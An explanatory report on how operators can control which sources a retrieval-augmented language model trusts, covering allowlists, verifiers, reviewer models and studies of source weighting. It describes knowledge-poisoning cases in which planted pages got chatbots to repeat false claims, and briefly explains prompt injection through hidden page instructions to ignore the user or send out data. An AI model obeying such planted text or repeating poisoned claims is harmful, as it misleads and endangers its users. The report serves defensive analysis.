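# External controls on which sources a retrieval-augmented language model believes: allowlists, verification, model review and human checking

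## How retrieved text becomes an answer, and where a control can act

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Chatbots with web access, the AI summaries above search results and many in-house help tools work this way. Retrieval lets a model use newer or more specialised facts than its training data contains, but errors in the fetched documents can also end up in the answer. An operator can let the answering model (the model that reads the documents and writes the answer) judge which documents to believe. Alternatively, the operator can place that judgement outside the model by restricting what the software may fetch, checking answers against evidence, or having a larger model or a person review them. This choice matters most with small models, those of roughly ten billion parameters or fewer, which operators pick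 because they are cheap and fast or run on local machines.

In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own little-visited website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the nonexistent 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International. Germain recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking, which Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) attributed to Claude having flagged the page as a possible joke. Gizmodo left open the possibility that Claude had not picked up the page yet.

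Google told the BBC that its filters keep 99% of results free of spam, as Infobae reported. That may well be true and still offer little protection here, because almost nobody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating reporters and one page was enough to dominate the topic. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a competing page with herself as champion, the assistant she tested still named Germain. In the Scientific American interview, Germain guessed that his page had risen in the rankings because of a few other blog posts and his BBC article, which had repeated the claim while explaining that it was false.

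### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software divides a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question comes in, the software embeds it the same way and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, commonly measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It pastes the closest few passages (the "top *k*") into the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its text, usually with links to the passages it used. In the notation of *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a retriever fetches a set of documents *D* from a corpus *C* for a question *q*, and the generator produces an output *y* conditioned on *q* and *D*.

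Evrópuvefur, for example, is a public service run by the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, before the service's relaunch for the referendum of August 2026. Its collection holds about 670 articles by experts, all approved by editors. An encoder called multilingual-e5-large embeds the questions and articles, and an approximate nearest-neighbour search picks the articles closest to each question. One of Google's Gemini models then receives those articles in its input and cites them in its answer.

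No step in this sequence checks whether a passage is true. Retrieval scores how close a passage is in topic, so a passage with the right figure and one with the wrong figure score about the same if the rest of the wording matches. Web search engines add other signals, such as a site's standing and the links that point to it, but these reflect prominence, and Germain's experience suggests that even a debunking can increase it. Evrópuvefur had a second mode in which the model searched the open web. In that mode, Einarsson and colleagues found that neither the fluency of an answer nor its fit to the question indicated whether experts would accept its sources.

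In the first mode, the simple pipeline, the software searches once, using the user's own words. In the second, which engineers call agentic RAG, the model writes its own search queries, reads the results, adds them to a working memory and decides whether to search again or stop. Mishra and colleagues explain that this helps with questions that need several facts in sequence, which a single search can rarely answer. However, a false passage from the first search can shape the second query, which may then retrieve more passages like it. An external control on such a system therefore has to apply at every search.

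The last step is citation, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that a passage is right. A link only shows where the passage came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and found all of them bad at citing news. Einarsson and colleagues regard that problem as receding and focus on a different one, that even an accurately cited source may not deserve trust.

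In this report, a model "believes a source" when it asserts a claim as true because a retrieved passage contains it. This can be tested without guessing at the model's inner states, by removing the passage or changing the figure in it and seeing whether the answer changes. An answer that only reports a claim does not count. When Gizmodo questioned ChatGPT some time after Germain's article, the answer linked to his page and described the story as coming from "a single misleading or humorous source". The system had retrieved the claim but no longer treated it as true. An error from the model's memory does not count either, because it does not come from a retrieved passage.

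### Four ways a retrieved claim can be bad

Some false claims are honest errors, made by authors who believed them, and nothing in the page's tone or purpose reveals them. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, posted two blog entries and two preprints about bixonimania, an eye disease she had invented. One of the preprints stated outright that the whole paper was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real by April 2024. Some scientists also cited the preprints in their own work, apparently without having read them. A system that retrieved one of these later papers would be retrieving an honest error by someone who believed the source.

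Stale claims are claims that used to be true. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's summary, *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several of them gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Careful curation does not prevent stale claims. Evrópuvefur's articles date from 2011 to 2013 and nobody has updated them since, and the only fault the expert reviewers flagged in them was that they were out of date.

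Stale pages probably also cause many wrong answers about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found 13.9% of chatbot answers on voting logistics outdated or inaccurate. It also found that 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated. Anthropic objected that part of the testing used its programming interface, where some safeguards may have been off. The researchers replied that a separate comparison with the web version had given similar results. The percentages do not show how many errors came from stale pages, other problems with the retrieved pages, or the models' own memory.

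Slanted claims come from authors with something to sell or a side to support. Each sentence may be true, since much of the slant comes from which facts the author includes. In a study Germain cited, roughly 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind drew on a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Gizmodo lists other examples from his reporting: an AI answer that called a brand of cannabis gummies "free from side effects", and answers about hair-transplant clinics and gold investment firms that came straight from press releases. It is harder to decide which sources count as slanted on political questions. Einarsson and colleagues distinguish edited journalism from outlets whose main function is to express positions, and add that such outlets have a legitimate place in democratic debate even where they are poor evidence for a fact.

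Planted claims are falsehoods that someone deliberately put online so that people or machines would repeat them. When the target is a retrieval system, researchers call this knowledge poisoning and have measured how often it succeeds. Germain did it as a demonstration, but others do it for money. The firm Podqi asked three assistants where to buy about 151 brands. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that sites impersonating real shops, reviving dead ones or selling knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. In the answers that showed such a site, the assistants recommended it 57% of the time and warned against it 9% of the time.

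Planting does not always work. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One plausible reason for the contrast with the hot dogs is that state propaganda attracts rebuttals, which a system can retrieve alongside the falsehood. But a published rebuttal does not guarantee a correct answer. When Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims in circulation, it got misinformation back both before and after it had published articles on those claims.

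The four kinds call for different remedies. Checking a page's date can catch outdated information but not a new lie, and checking who profits helps more with slant than with typing errors. The kinds can also be hard to tell apart, because a page seldom reveals its author's intent. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes thinking he had missed something major in his reporting, until he found that the AI search answers were drawing on a real company's fictional website. A system retrieves such a site in the same way whether or not anyone meant it to deceive.

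This list leaves out two related problems. One is that a model can misreport sources that are correct. Gemini once reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals in Britain for the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber, Full Fact traced the number to subtracting July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526, which left the arrivals of 1 August in the figure. Judging the sources would not have prevented the error, though checking the finished answer might have. The other problem is prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions to the model, such as a command to ignore its user or to send data somewhere, perhaps in white letters on a white background. Prompt injection affects what the model does, whereas a false claim affects what it asserts. The main defence is to stop the model from following instructions in text it has fetched, but this does not stop it from repeating false content,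 such as a wrong dose, which is the subject here.

### Where a control can act

The earliest control acts before retrieval, when whoever runs the index or search tool decides which documents the system can reach, usually without knowing what anyone will ask. Controls of this kind include an allowlist, which is a list of permitted sources that software enforces, and a curated corpus like Evrópuvefur's. Search companies also act at this point. On 15 May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), Google changed its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search. Sites that break the policy may drop in the rankings or be removed from them. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, notes that Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. The rules prohibit techniques such as hidden text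 and mass-produced pages, but they don't cover honest mistakes or outdated dosage tables.

Between retrieval and generation, the software has both the question and the retrieved passages. It can drop passages, reorder them, or weight them by their sources' track records. It can also compare them with one another, which a list drawn up in advance cannot do. The operator sets the rules, and the software applies them to each question.

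After the model generates an answer, a verifier can test whether given evidence supports each claim, or a larger reviewer model can judge the whole answer with its sources. A supported claim can still be false. A verifier that checks only the retrieved page would pass the claim about Germain's championship, because the page supports it.

The last point where a control can act is before a person relies on the answer. An expert can approve it, or the user can open the source. Germain doubts that many users do, and he told Scientific American that traffic from Google to other sites has fallen by as much as 70% for certain kinds of search since AI summaries arrived. A check that depends on the reader's diligence is therefore weak unless it is somebody's job to do it.

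A control at any stage can admit a false claim or block a true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system retrieves 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and that a filter admits 20% of the false claims and blocks 10% of the true ones. Then 20 false and 810 true claims get through, so the false share falls from 10% to 2.4%, but the filter has blocked 90 true claims to remove 80 false ones. In general, if a share *f* of the retrieved claims is false, and the filter admits false claims at rate *a* and blocks true ones at rate *b*, the false share afterwards is *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)). If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, the same filter removes 8 false claims and blocks 99 true ones. A filter's value therefore depends on how many of the retrieved claims are false and on how much each kind of error harms the person asking. Blocked true claims are also harder to notice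 than admitted false ones, because the system either abstains (declines to answer) or answers from the model's memory without a source.

### An invented example: the dose limit

The following case, including the drug and all the figures, is invented. A clinic runs a small model with web search, and a nurse asks it for the maximum daily dose of tarvexin for an adult with severe kidney disease. The search returns six documents.

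| Document | Date | Daily maximum given | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulator, current page | March 2025 | 20 mg | The limit in force |
| Same regulator, older page still online | 2019 | 40 mg | The limit until the regulator lowered it |
| Patient forum post | 2024 | 10 mg | The poster's own prescription |
| Blog A | January 2026 | 80 mg | The author misread the limit for healthy kidneys |
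| Blog B | April 2026 | 80 mg | Copied from Blog A |
| Blog C | June 2026 | 80 mg | Copied from Blog B |

The right answer is 20 mg. None of these sources is meant to deceive. The blogs contain an honest error and two copies of it, the older regulator page is out of date, and the forum post is accurate about one patient but gives no general limit. All six sources match the question closely, so topic similarity cannot separate them. The table's last column would settle the matter, but the model doesn't receive it. Counting documents favours 80 mg, as does preferring the newest page. If a control lets that figure through, the nurse reads a limit four times too high. A control that discards outliers might wrongly remove the current regulator page, the only source that gives 20 mg.

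## Can a small model judge its sources itself?

The clinic's model has six documents in front of it, with four different figures for the daily limit. If it could work out for itself that the regulator's current page outranks the others, the clinic would need no control outside the model. The argument for placing the judgement elsewhere has four premises:

1. When retrieved documents disagree, the right answer depends on how much weight each source gets.
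2. Small models weigh sources badly.
3. Instructions in the prompt do not repair this.
4. A component outside the answering model can weigh sources better.

Few people would dispute that the weight a model gives each source matters when documents disagree, although on many questions the retrieved pages agree or one of them settles the answer. Whether an outside component does better depends on the component, because a list of permitted sites and a human reviewer fail in different ways. Two groups of researchers tested the other two claims, which are about how models behave, in 2026. Even if both are true, they only count against using a small model without retraining it, with or without better instructions. An operator could still retrain the model or pay for a larger one.

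### Recognising the better source and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which sources with different track records contradicted each other about a simple fact, such as where something is or when it will happen. In one version of a scenario, the source supporting answer A had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the source supporting answer B in four of eight. Another version swapped the two records and changed nothing else. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which answer it chose, so that neither reply could influence the other.

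Their history-swap effect measures how much the swap changes the choice:

Δ = Pr(chooses B, when B's source has the better record) − Pr(chooses B, when A's source has the better record)

A model scores 100 percentage points if it always sides with the better record, and 0 if its choices do not depend on the records. The table gives results for nine of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, except for the column of valid answers, which covers all 500 scenarios.

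| Model | Valid answers | Names the source with the better record | History-swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 20.8% | 0.0% | not measurable |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.7% | 19.0% | 8.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.9% | 48.8% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 87.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.6% | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2% | 100% | 73.0 |
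| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100.0 |

Only the first four have fewer than ten billion parameters (the number before the "B" gives the size in billions). The 2B model gave no valid answer to 79.2% of the requests, and the 4B model gave none to 54.3%. Zhang and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, so these two models' low recognition scores probably reflect trouble with the required format as well as with the question.

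The results for Qwen3.5-9B are more informative because all its answers were valid. It named the better source 87.2% of the time, but swapping the records changed its choice by only 0.3 points. Moving one of the events to a later hour changed its choice by 32.2 points, and changing the order of the reports changed it by 20.8, although order is not evidence. The 87.2% may also overstate the model's ability, because it almost never recognised when the two sources had equal records.

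These choices have no official right answer, so the history-swap effect measures influence, not accuracy. A rough calculation still suggests how a good judge would choose. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time adds no information, while one that is right seven times in eight makes its answer seven times as likely as the alternative (0.875 against 0.125). If nothing else in the scenario favours either answer, a good judge should always choose the answer from the source with the better record. That would give an effect of 100 points, so an effect near 0 is hard to defend in these scenarios.

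The table isn't a reliable ranking of trustworthiness, though. Eight reports make a short record, and a good record on delivery times is little evidence of accuracy about drug doses. A model that follows every stated record would also follow a made-up one. Zhang and colleagues warn that relying more on a cue may not improve decisions outside their scenarios, and that people could exploit this reliance by describing sources misleadingly.

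Model size does not reliably predict the effect either. The three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters scored between 0.0 and 4.0 points. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the 4B model, although the 4B model's score counts only the pairs where it gave two valid answers. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Qwen and InternVL models without step-by-step reasoning and the commercial models on their providers' own settings, which may account for some of the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol recognised the better source equally well but differed by almost 94 points in how much they acted on it, so anyone who wants a larger model to review a small one's sources should test that particular model first.

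In a further set of questions, the scenario included a trusted record that stated the answer outright, and Qwen3.5-9B answered every question correctly. The model could read and use the evidence, but it did not weigh two sources by their track records. If something outside the model established which document to trust, a model like this might well be able to answer correctly from it.

### Reputation against repetition

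Web pages rarely come with a reliability score. Usually the model has only a source's name and perhaps a hint of what kind of organisation is behind it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how such information affects 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, five of them small. The tests used 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional subjects such as people, buildings and products. The tables in a pair differ in one value, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to each value without source names, then again with each table attributed to an invented source. They call the change in probability the model's "source preference". Because both the facts and the sources are fictional, the model cannot rely on prior knowledge of them.

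Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media accounts. They also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Small models therefore do distinguish between sources, and many people would accept roughly the same order as a starting point, at least for official facts.

However, this preference is for types of source, and a single type can include both good and bad pages. In the dose example, a model that favours government agencies would favour both the regulator's current page and its outdated one.

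The preference is also easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues showed models one table from a government agency and two copies of a conflicting table from a single social media account. All 13 models shifted toward the social media user's value, by an average of 30 points. The average shift was 34 points when the two copies came from different accounts, but only 6 when the researchers named both accounts above a single copy. Repeating the table mattered much more than adding a second person who agreed.

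This is a serious weakness in a retrieval system, which can easily fetch a press release along with several articles that reprint it. In the dose example, three blogs repeat 80 mg and one page gives 20 mg. The blogs' wording would vary more than Schuster and colleagues' identical tables, so the repetition might have a weaker effect, but it would probably still push a model toward 80 mg. The researchers note that an operator could remove the duplicates in their simple setting, but that this is harder with real documents.

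A cautious model would decline to choose between two equally plausible tables. Schuster and colleagues allowed for this by including a third answer, "Can't be answered". The five small models gave it an average probability of between 0.2% and 2.9% without source names, and at most 3.8% with them. Some larger models gave it a much higher probability, such as Qwen2.5-32B with 59.4% when no sources were named, but OLMo-2 32B stayed at 0.2%. This suggests that a small model will nearly always pick a side when pages conflict, and its answer may not show the user that the pages disagreed.

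Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model chose the same source that its answers favoured, though its stated preference was usually stronger. In 38, it chose the other source. An operator who asks a model for its opinion of sources may therefore learn little about which ones its answers will follow. Zhang and colleagues' results on track records suggest the same problem.

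### Whether instructions repair it

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how to judge its sources. Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This strengthened the preference for institutional sources, but in most cases it did not restore the order of preference the models had shown without repetition.

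Zhang and colleagues took the remedy apart to see which part works. They tried five versions of the prompt on Qwen3.5-9B and two of the 27B models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B:

- the original text;
- the original with irrelevant material added, to check whether extra length alone changes anything;
- the original with the facts about each source restated in prose;
- the same facts set out as a ledger, organised by source;
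- the ledger with a rule on how to weigh evidence.

Restating the facts raised the history-swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the facts as a ledger made no reliable further difference. The rule added 39.2 and 47.2 points respectively, raising the effect to about 65 points in both models. The claim that instructions do not help is therefore too strong for models of this size.

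The 9B model responded differently. Its history-swap effect stayed between 0.2 and 0.6 points in all five versions, so the instruction did not have the effect an operator would have written it for. The rule made the model more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate evidence, but every version with added text also made it more sensitive to the order of the reports. This was the only small model in the experiment, and the results may not hold for others under ten billion parameters.

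Even the larger models' success depends on restated facts that include each source's track record, which an operator may not have. On the open web, somebody has to find that record before it can go in a prompt. An operator who has done so has already judged the sources outside the model, and the prompt only passes on that judgement. A list of trusted sites in the instructions also passes on an outside judgement, and it is only advisory as long as the software still gives the model every other page it finds.

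Training is a stronger control than instructions. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in their study, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave without the repetition. The training examples involved newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts, which did not appear in training.

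With a prompt about credibility, the trained copy reacted much less to repetition. In tests of a government source against an unattributed claim, the shift caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In tests of government against social media, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

This result is the best evidence that a small model can get better at judging sources, and it shows that the weakness is not due to size alone. But it covers only one model choosing between tables of invented facts, and the researchers do not know whether it holds for realistic documents. The training also makes the model's source preferences more consistent without establishing whether they were right. If a model wrongly trusts an outdated government page, the training would help it keep trusting that page when better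 sources outnumber it. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources suits every context, and that individuals are sometimes more credible than institutions.

### Chatbots on the live web

Tests that force models to choose between invented facts may underestimate how well they perform in use, since on the web a system can search again and find a rebuttal. The strongest support for this comes from a test of six popular chatbots on foreign propaganda, which Huo reported for NPR in August 2026. NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online and rates the reliability of news sites. They asked each chatbot two questions about each of 15 false narratives, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true.

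The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR also compared how often chatbots and ordinary search engines failed completely. A chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often. In an answer about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. According to the argument for external control, a small model cannot be relied on to make this kind of judgement.

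We can't learn much about small models from this test, though, because it used the best-known commercial chatbots. It also could not separate the model's judgement from the effect of the search system, which had already chosen the pages. Companies can also correct failures outside the model. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for those queries.

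Bad sources still seemed to have an effect, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in those where it succeeded. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told Huo that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually gives a better answer. His observation is consistent with the improvement Zhang and colleagues got from their 27B models, but it is based on his experience with large products.

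Another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found a similar failure rate for Western products. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, against 53% for seven Chinese ones. Most of the difference came from refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Such refusals have little to do with abstention as a safeguard, because good evidence may well settle the question. Many small open models come from Chinese companies, so operators would do well to check whether the downloaded versions refuse in the same way.

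A study by the startup Forum AI was less favourable. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers to foreign-policy questions, and ChatGPT did so in 51%. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, so readers may want to treat the figures with some caution. The figures don't necessarily contradict NPR's result, because NPR's main test scored whether an answer rejected the falsehood, and an answer can do that while citing Chinese state media to report what Beijing claims.

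### Sites without a reputation

Chatbots seem to do worse when nobody has yet said anything about the source. In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in Politico of how chatbots handle "pink slime" sites, which are partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. Novaknown's summary of the audit, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), reports that 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited at least one such site. ChatGPT had the highest rate at 70.8% and Grok the lowest at 29.2%. Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan.

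The differences between chatbots rest on few answers. The published rates are all consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean that ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 answers and Grok in 7. The analysts also based their questions on recent articles from 12 partisan sites, according to *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增* in the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. The 48.2% therefore applies to subjects that a partisan site has covered, and the rate for all election questions is presumably lower. A slanted page can also be accurate, so citing one does not show that the answer was false.

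NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown also notes that Politico did not replicate the audit. The earlier test with NPR is less open to suspicion because NPR analysed the answers itself and the chatbots did fairly well.

NPR's own reporting later supported part of the audit (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. The answer opened by crediting the Democrat Sean McCann with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR could not establish who ran the site. It was one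 of a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight had identified, most of them promoting Democrats. Google's products did not promote the sites, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on the search system and its filters.

ChatGPT spotted Chinese state media in one answer but missed the Kalamazoo Beacon in another. One likely reason is that, as with the hot dogs, it had few rebuttals to retrieve in the second case. In the NPR test, by contrast, NewsGuard had a fact-check for every narrative. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom Huo interviewed, found in a working paper that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. American local news is moving in that direction. NewsGuard counts 1,179 pink slime sites, while Northwestern University counts 937 surviving daily newspapers, according to 聯合新聞網.

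In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the prompt included each source's record, but a system that retrieves a story from the Kalamazoo Beacon gets no such record. The site's code labels its stories as news articles and describes the outlet as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. NPR saw the pattern by going through everything the site had published. In Alaska, it took reporters at the Juneau Independent to identify the political groups behind two similar sites. A larger model also lacks the publisher's record unless it looks up the publisher as well as the story, and the NewsGuard audit suggests that even the leading chatbots rarely tell users who the publisher is.

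## Allowlists: restricting what can be retrieved

An operator who doubts that a model will identify who is behind the Kalamazoo Beacon can stop the software from retrieving that site. An allowlist does this by limiting retrieval to permitted sources, which people usually choose site by site.

A blocklist names forbidden sources and lets everything else through, including unknown sites. When Germain published his hot-dog ranking, nobody had a reason to put his website on a blocklist, but an allowlist would have kept it out unless somebody had chosen to include it. A blocklist may also have a size limit. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, the company's search tool accepts at most 100 blocked domains, fewer than a tenth of the pink slime sites that NewsGuard has counted.

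An advisory list in the model's instructions may name the same sites as an allowlist, but it enforces nothing. A curated corpus is stricter than an allowlist because people approve each document instead of each site. An allowlist admits new pages on a permitted site even if the operator has never read them.

### How search tools apply the list

OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers send a list of allowed domains to the search tool. A domain is a site's registered name, and large sites often divide it into subdomains, such as one for news and one for an archive. In both tools, an entry for a domain covers all its subdomains. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for one subdomain covers only that subdomain. An entry can also include a path, the part of an address after the site's name, which often corresponds to one section of the site.

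Anthropic provides searching and fetching as separate tools with separate allowlists. The search tool returns results for a query, while the fetch tool opens a particular page and reads it in full. Allowlist entries that include a path work for searching but not for fetching.

| Entry on the allowlist | Page | Search | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | A page on one of its subdomains | Allowed | Allowed |
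| One subdomain | A page elsewhere on the site | Refused | Refused |
| One section, by its path | A page in that section | Allowed | Refused |

If an operator copies a path entry into both lists, the fetch tool will never match it and will refuse pages it should open, which is annoying but safe. The same entry is more dangerous on a blocklist, because the fetch tool will open pages the operator meant to forbid.

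Search and fetching each need their own allowlist. Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but these include links the user pasted and links from earlier search and fetch results. If a permitted page links to a blog, the model could open the blog unless the fetch tool has its own list. When a company runs the Claude desktop app through another cloud provider, the app's network allowlist controls fetching, but searches run on the provider's side, according to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*. A company that set only the network allowlist would not have filtered its search results.

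Support for allowlists also varies between models. The software company Posit offers a function that lets either Claude or Google's Gemini fetch web pages, but according to Posit's *tool_web_fetch*, restricting it to certain domains works only with Claude. An operator who switches models could therefore lose the restriction without changing the allowlist.

The hosted tools serve their makers' own models. A clinic that runs a small model on its own machines needs other software to apply an allowlist, such as the tool described in Docker's *Fetch Tool*. That tool compares each address with the list before making any network connection, so a forbidden site never receives a request.

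Operators can also check afterwards whether a filter worked. OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, which is usually more than the answer cites. A user on the company's developer forum ran this check and reported in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases* that blocked domains had turned up in 13 of 213 tests. Later runs ranged from 5 to 65. Another participant could not reproduce the problem, and the user did not see it again in two or three further runs, so the cause remains unclear. This is one person's report about a blocklist, but the check is easy enough to run on an allowlist too.

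### When the search finds nothing, or never runs

An allowlist alone cannot make a model abstain from answering. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a search with no matches returns an empty list of results, not an error. The model still writes a reply, possibly from memory. An operator who wants abstention has to build it in, for instance by showing a fixed message whenever the results are empty.

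The model may also skip the search. Claude decides when to search, and Anthropic describes it as answering directly when a question concerns established facts, which a maximum dose could easily seem to be. By default, OpenAI's tool also leaves the choice to the model. The forum user had changed a setting to make the model search, and an operator who relies on an allowlist should probably do the same. The list controls only what the model reads while answering, not what it learned from the open web during training.

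### A test with neurology questions

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck and colleagues, 2025) measured how enforcing an allowlist affects answers to 130 neurology questions, half factual and half describing a patient. The questions came from an earlier study, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025), which drew on 13 guidelines.

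The researchers tested three versions of Perplexity, a commercial AI search service. They asked each version every question four times with the whole web available, and four times with retrieval restricted to two domains, the website of the American Academy of Neurology, which wrote the guidelines, and the website of its journals. They also put each question four times to OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches only biomedical literature.

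This produced 3,640 answers. Two neurologists rated each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the last column of the table, wrong answers score 0, inaccurate answers 1 and correct answers 2.

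| Perplexity version | Underlying model | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites | Change in mean score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 78.1% | +0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) |
| Sonar-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B, with room for more sources | 79.8% | 87.7% | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.2% | 89.0% | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |

OpenEvidence answered correctly 82.5% of the time. It returned the same answer whenever the researchers repeated a question, so its 520 ratings cover only 130 different answers.

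The allowlist increased the share of correct answers in all three versions of Perplexity, but it noticeably reduced wrong answers only in Sonar, where it cut the 11.7% rate seen with open search by about a third. In the other two versions, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so nearly all of their improvement came from answers that had been inaccurate rather than wrong. Because potentially harmful answers counted as wrong, the allowlist probably improved patient safety less than the rise in correct answers suggests.

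Masanneck and colleagues also compared each answer's rating with the sources it cited. When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog, a news site or a general health portal, the odds of a higher rating were half as large (odds ratio 0.50, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.66). When it cited the Academy or its journals, the odds were about twice as large (2.18, 1.64 to 2.89). Halving odds of 2 to 1, for example, lowers a probability from 67% to 50%.

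For Sonar-Pro, only citing the Academy or its journals was significantly associated with answer quality (an odds ratio of 6.85). For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source was. These ratios do not prove that the sources caused the better or worse answers, since an obscure question may both lead the search to blogs and be harder to answer. The comparison between open and restricted search is stronger evidence because it uses the same questions for both.

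Masanneck and colleagues suggest that less capable models benefit most from not having to judge mixed sources. The results do not show that small models would gain most of all, because even the weakest version used a model with 70 billion parameters, about seven times the size of the largest small models. Sonar-Pro used the same model and gained less than half as much as Sonar, so model size cannot explain the difference between those two.

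A small model might gain more from an allowlist because it is worse at weighing sources, or less because it has trouble applying a guideline to a patient. All three Perplexity versions did better on factual questions than on patient cases, with or without the allowlist. Small models may handle simple facts well, since Zhang and colleagues' 9B model answered correctly every time a trusted record stated the answer.

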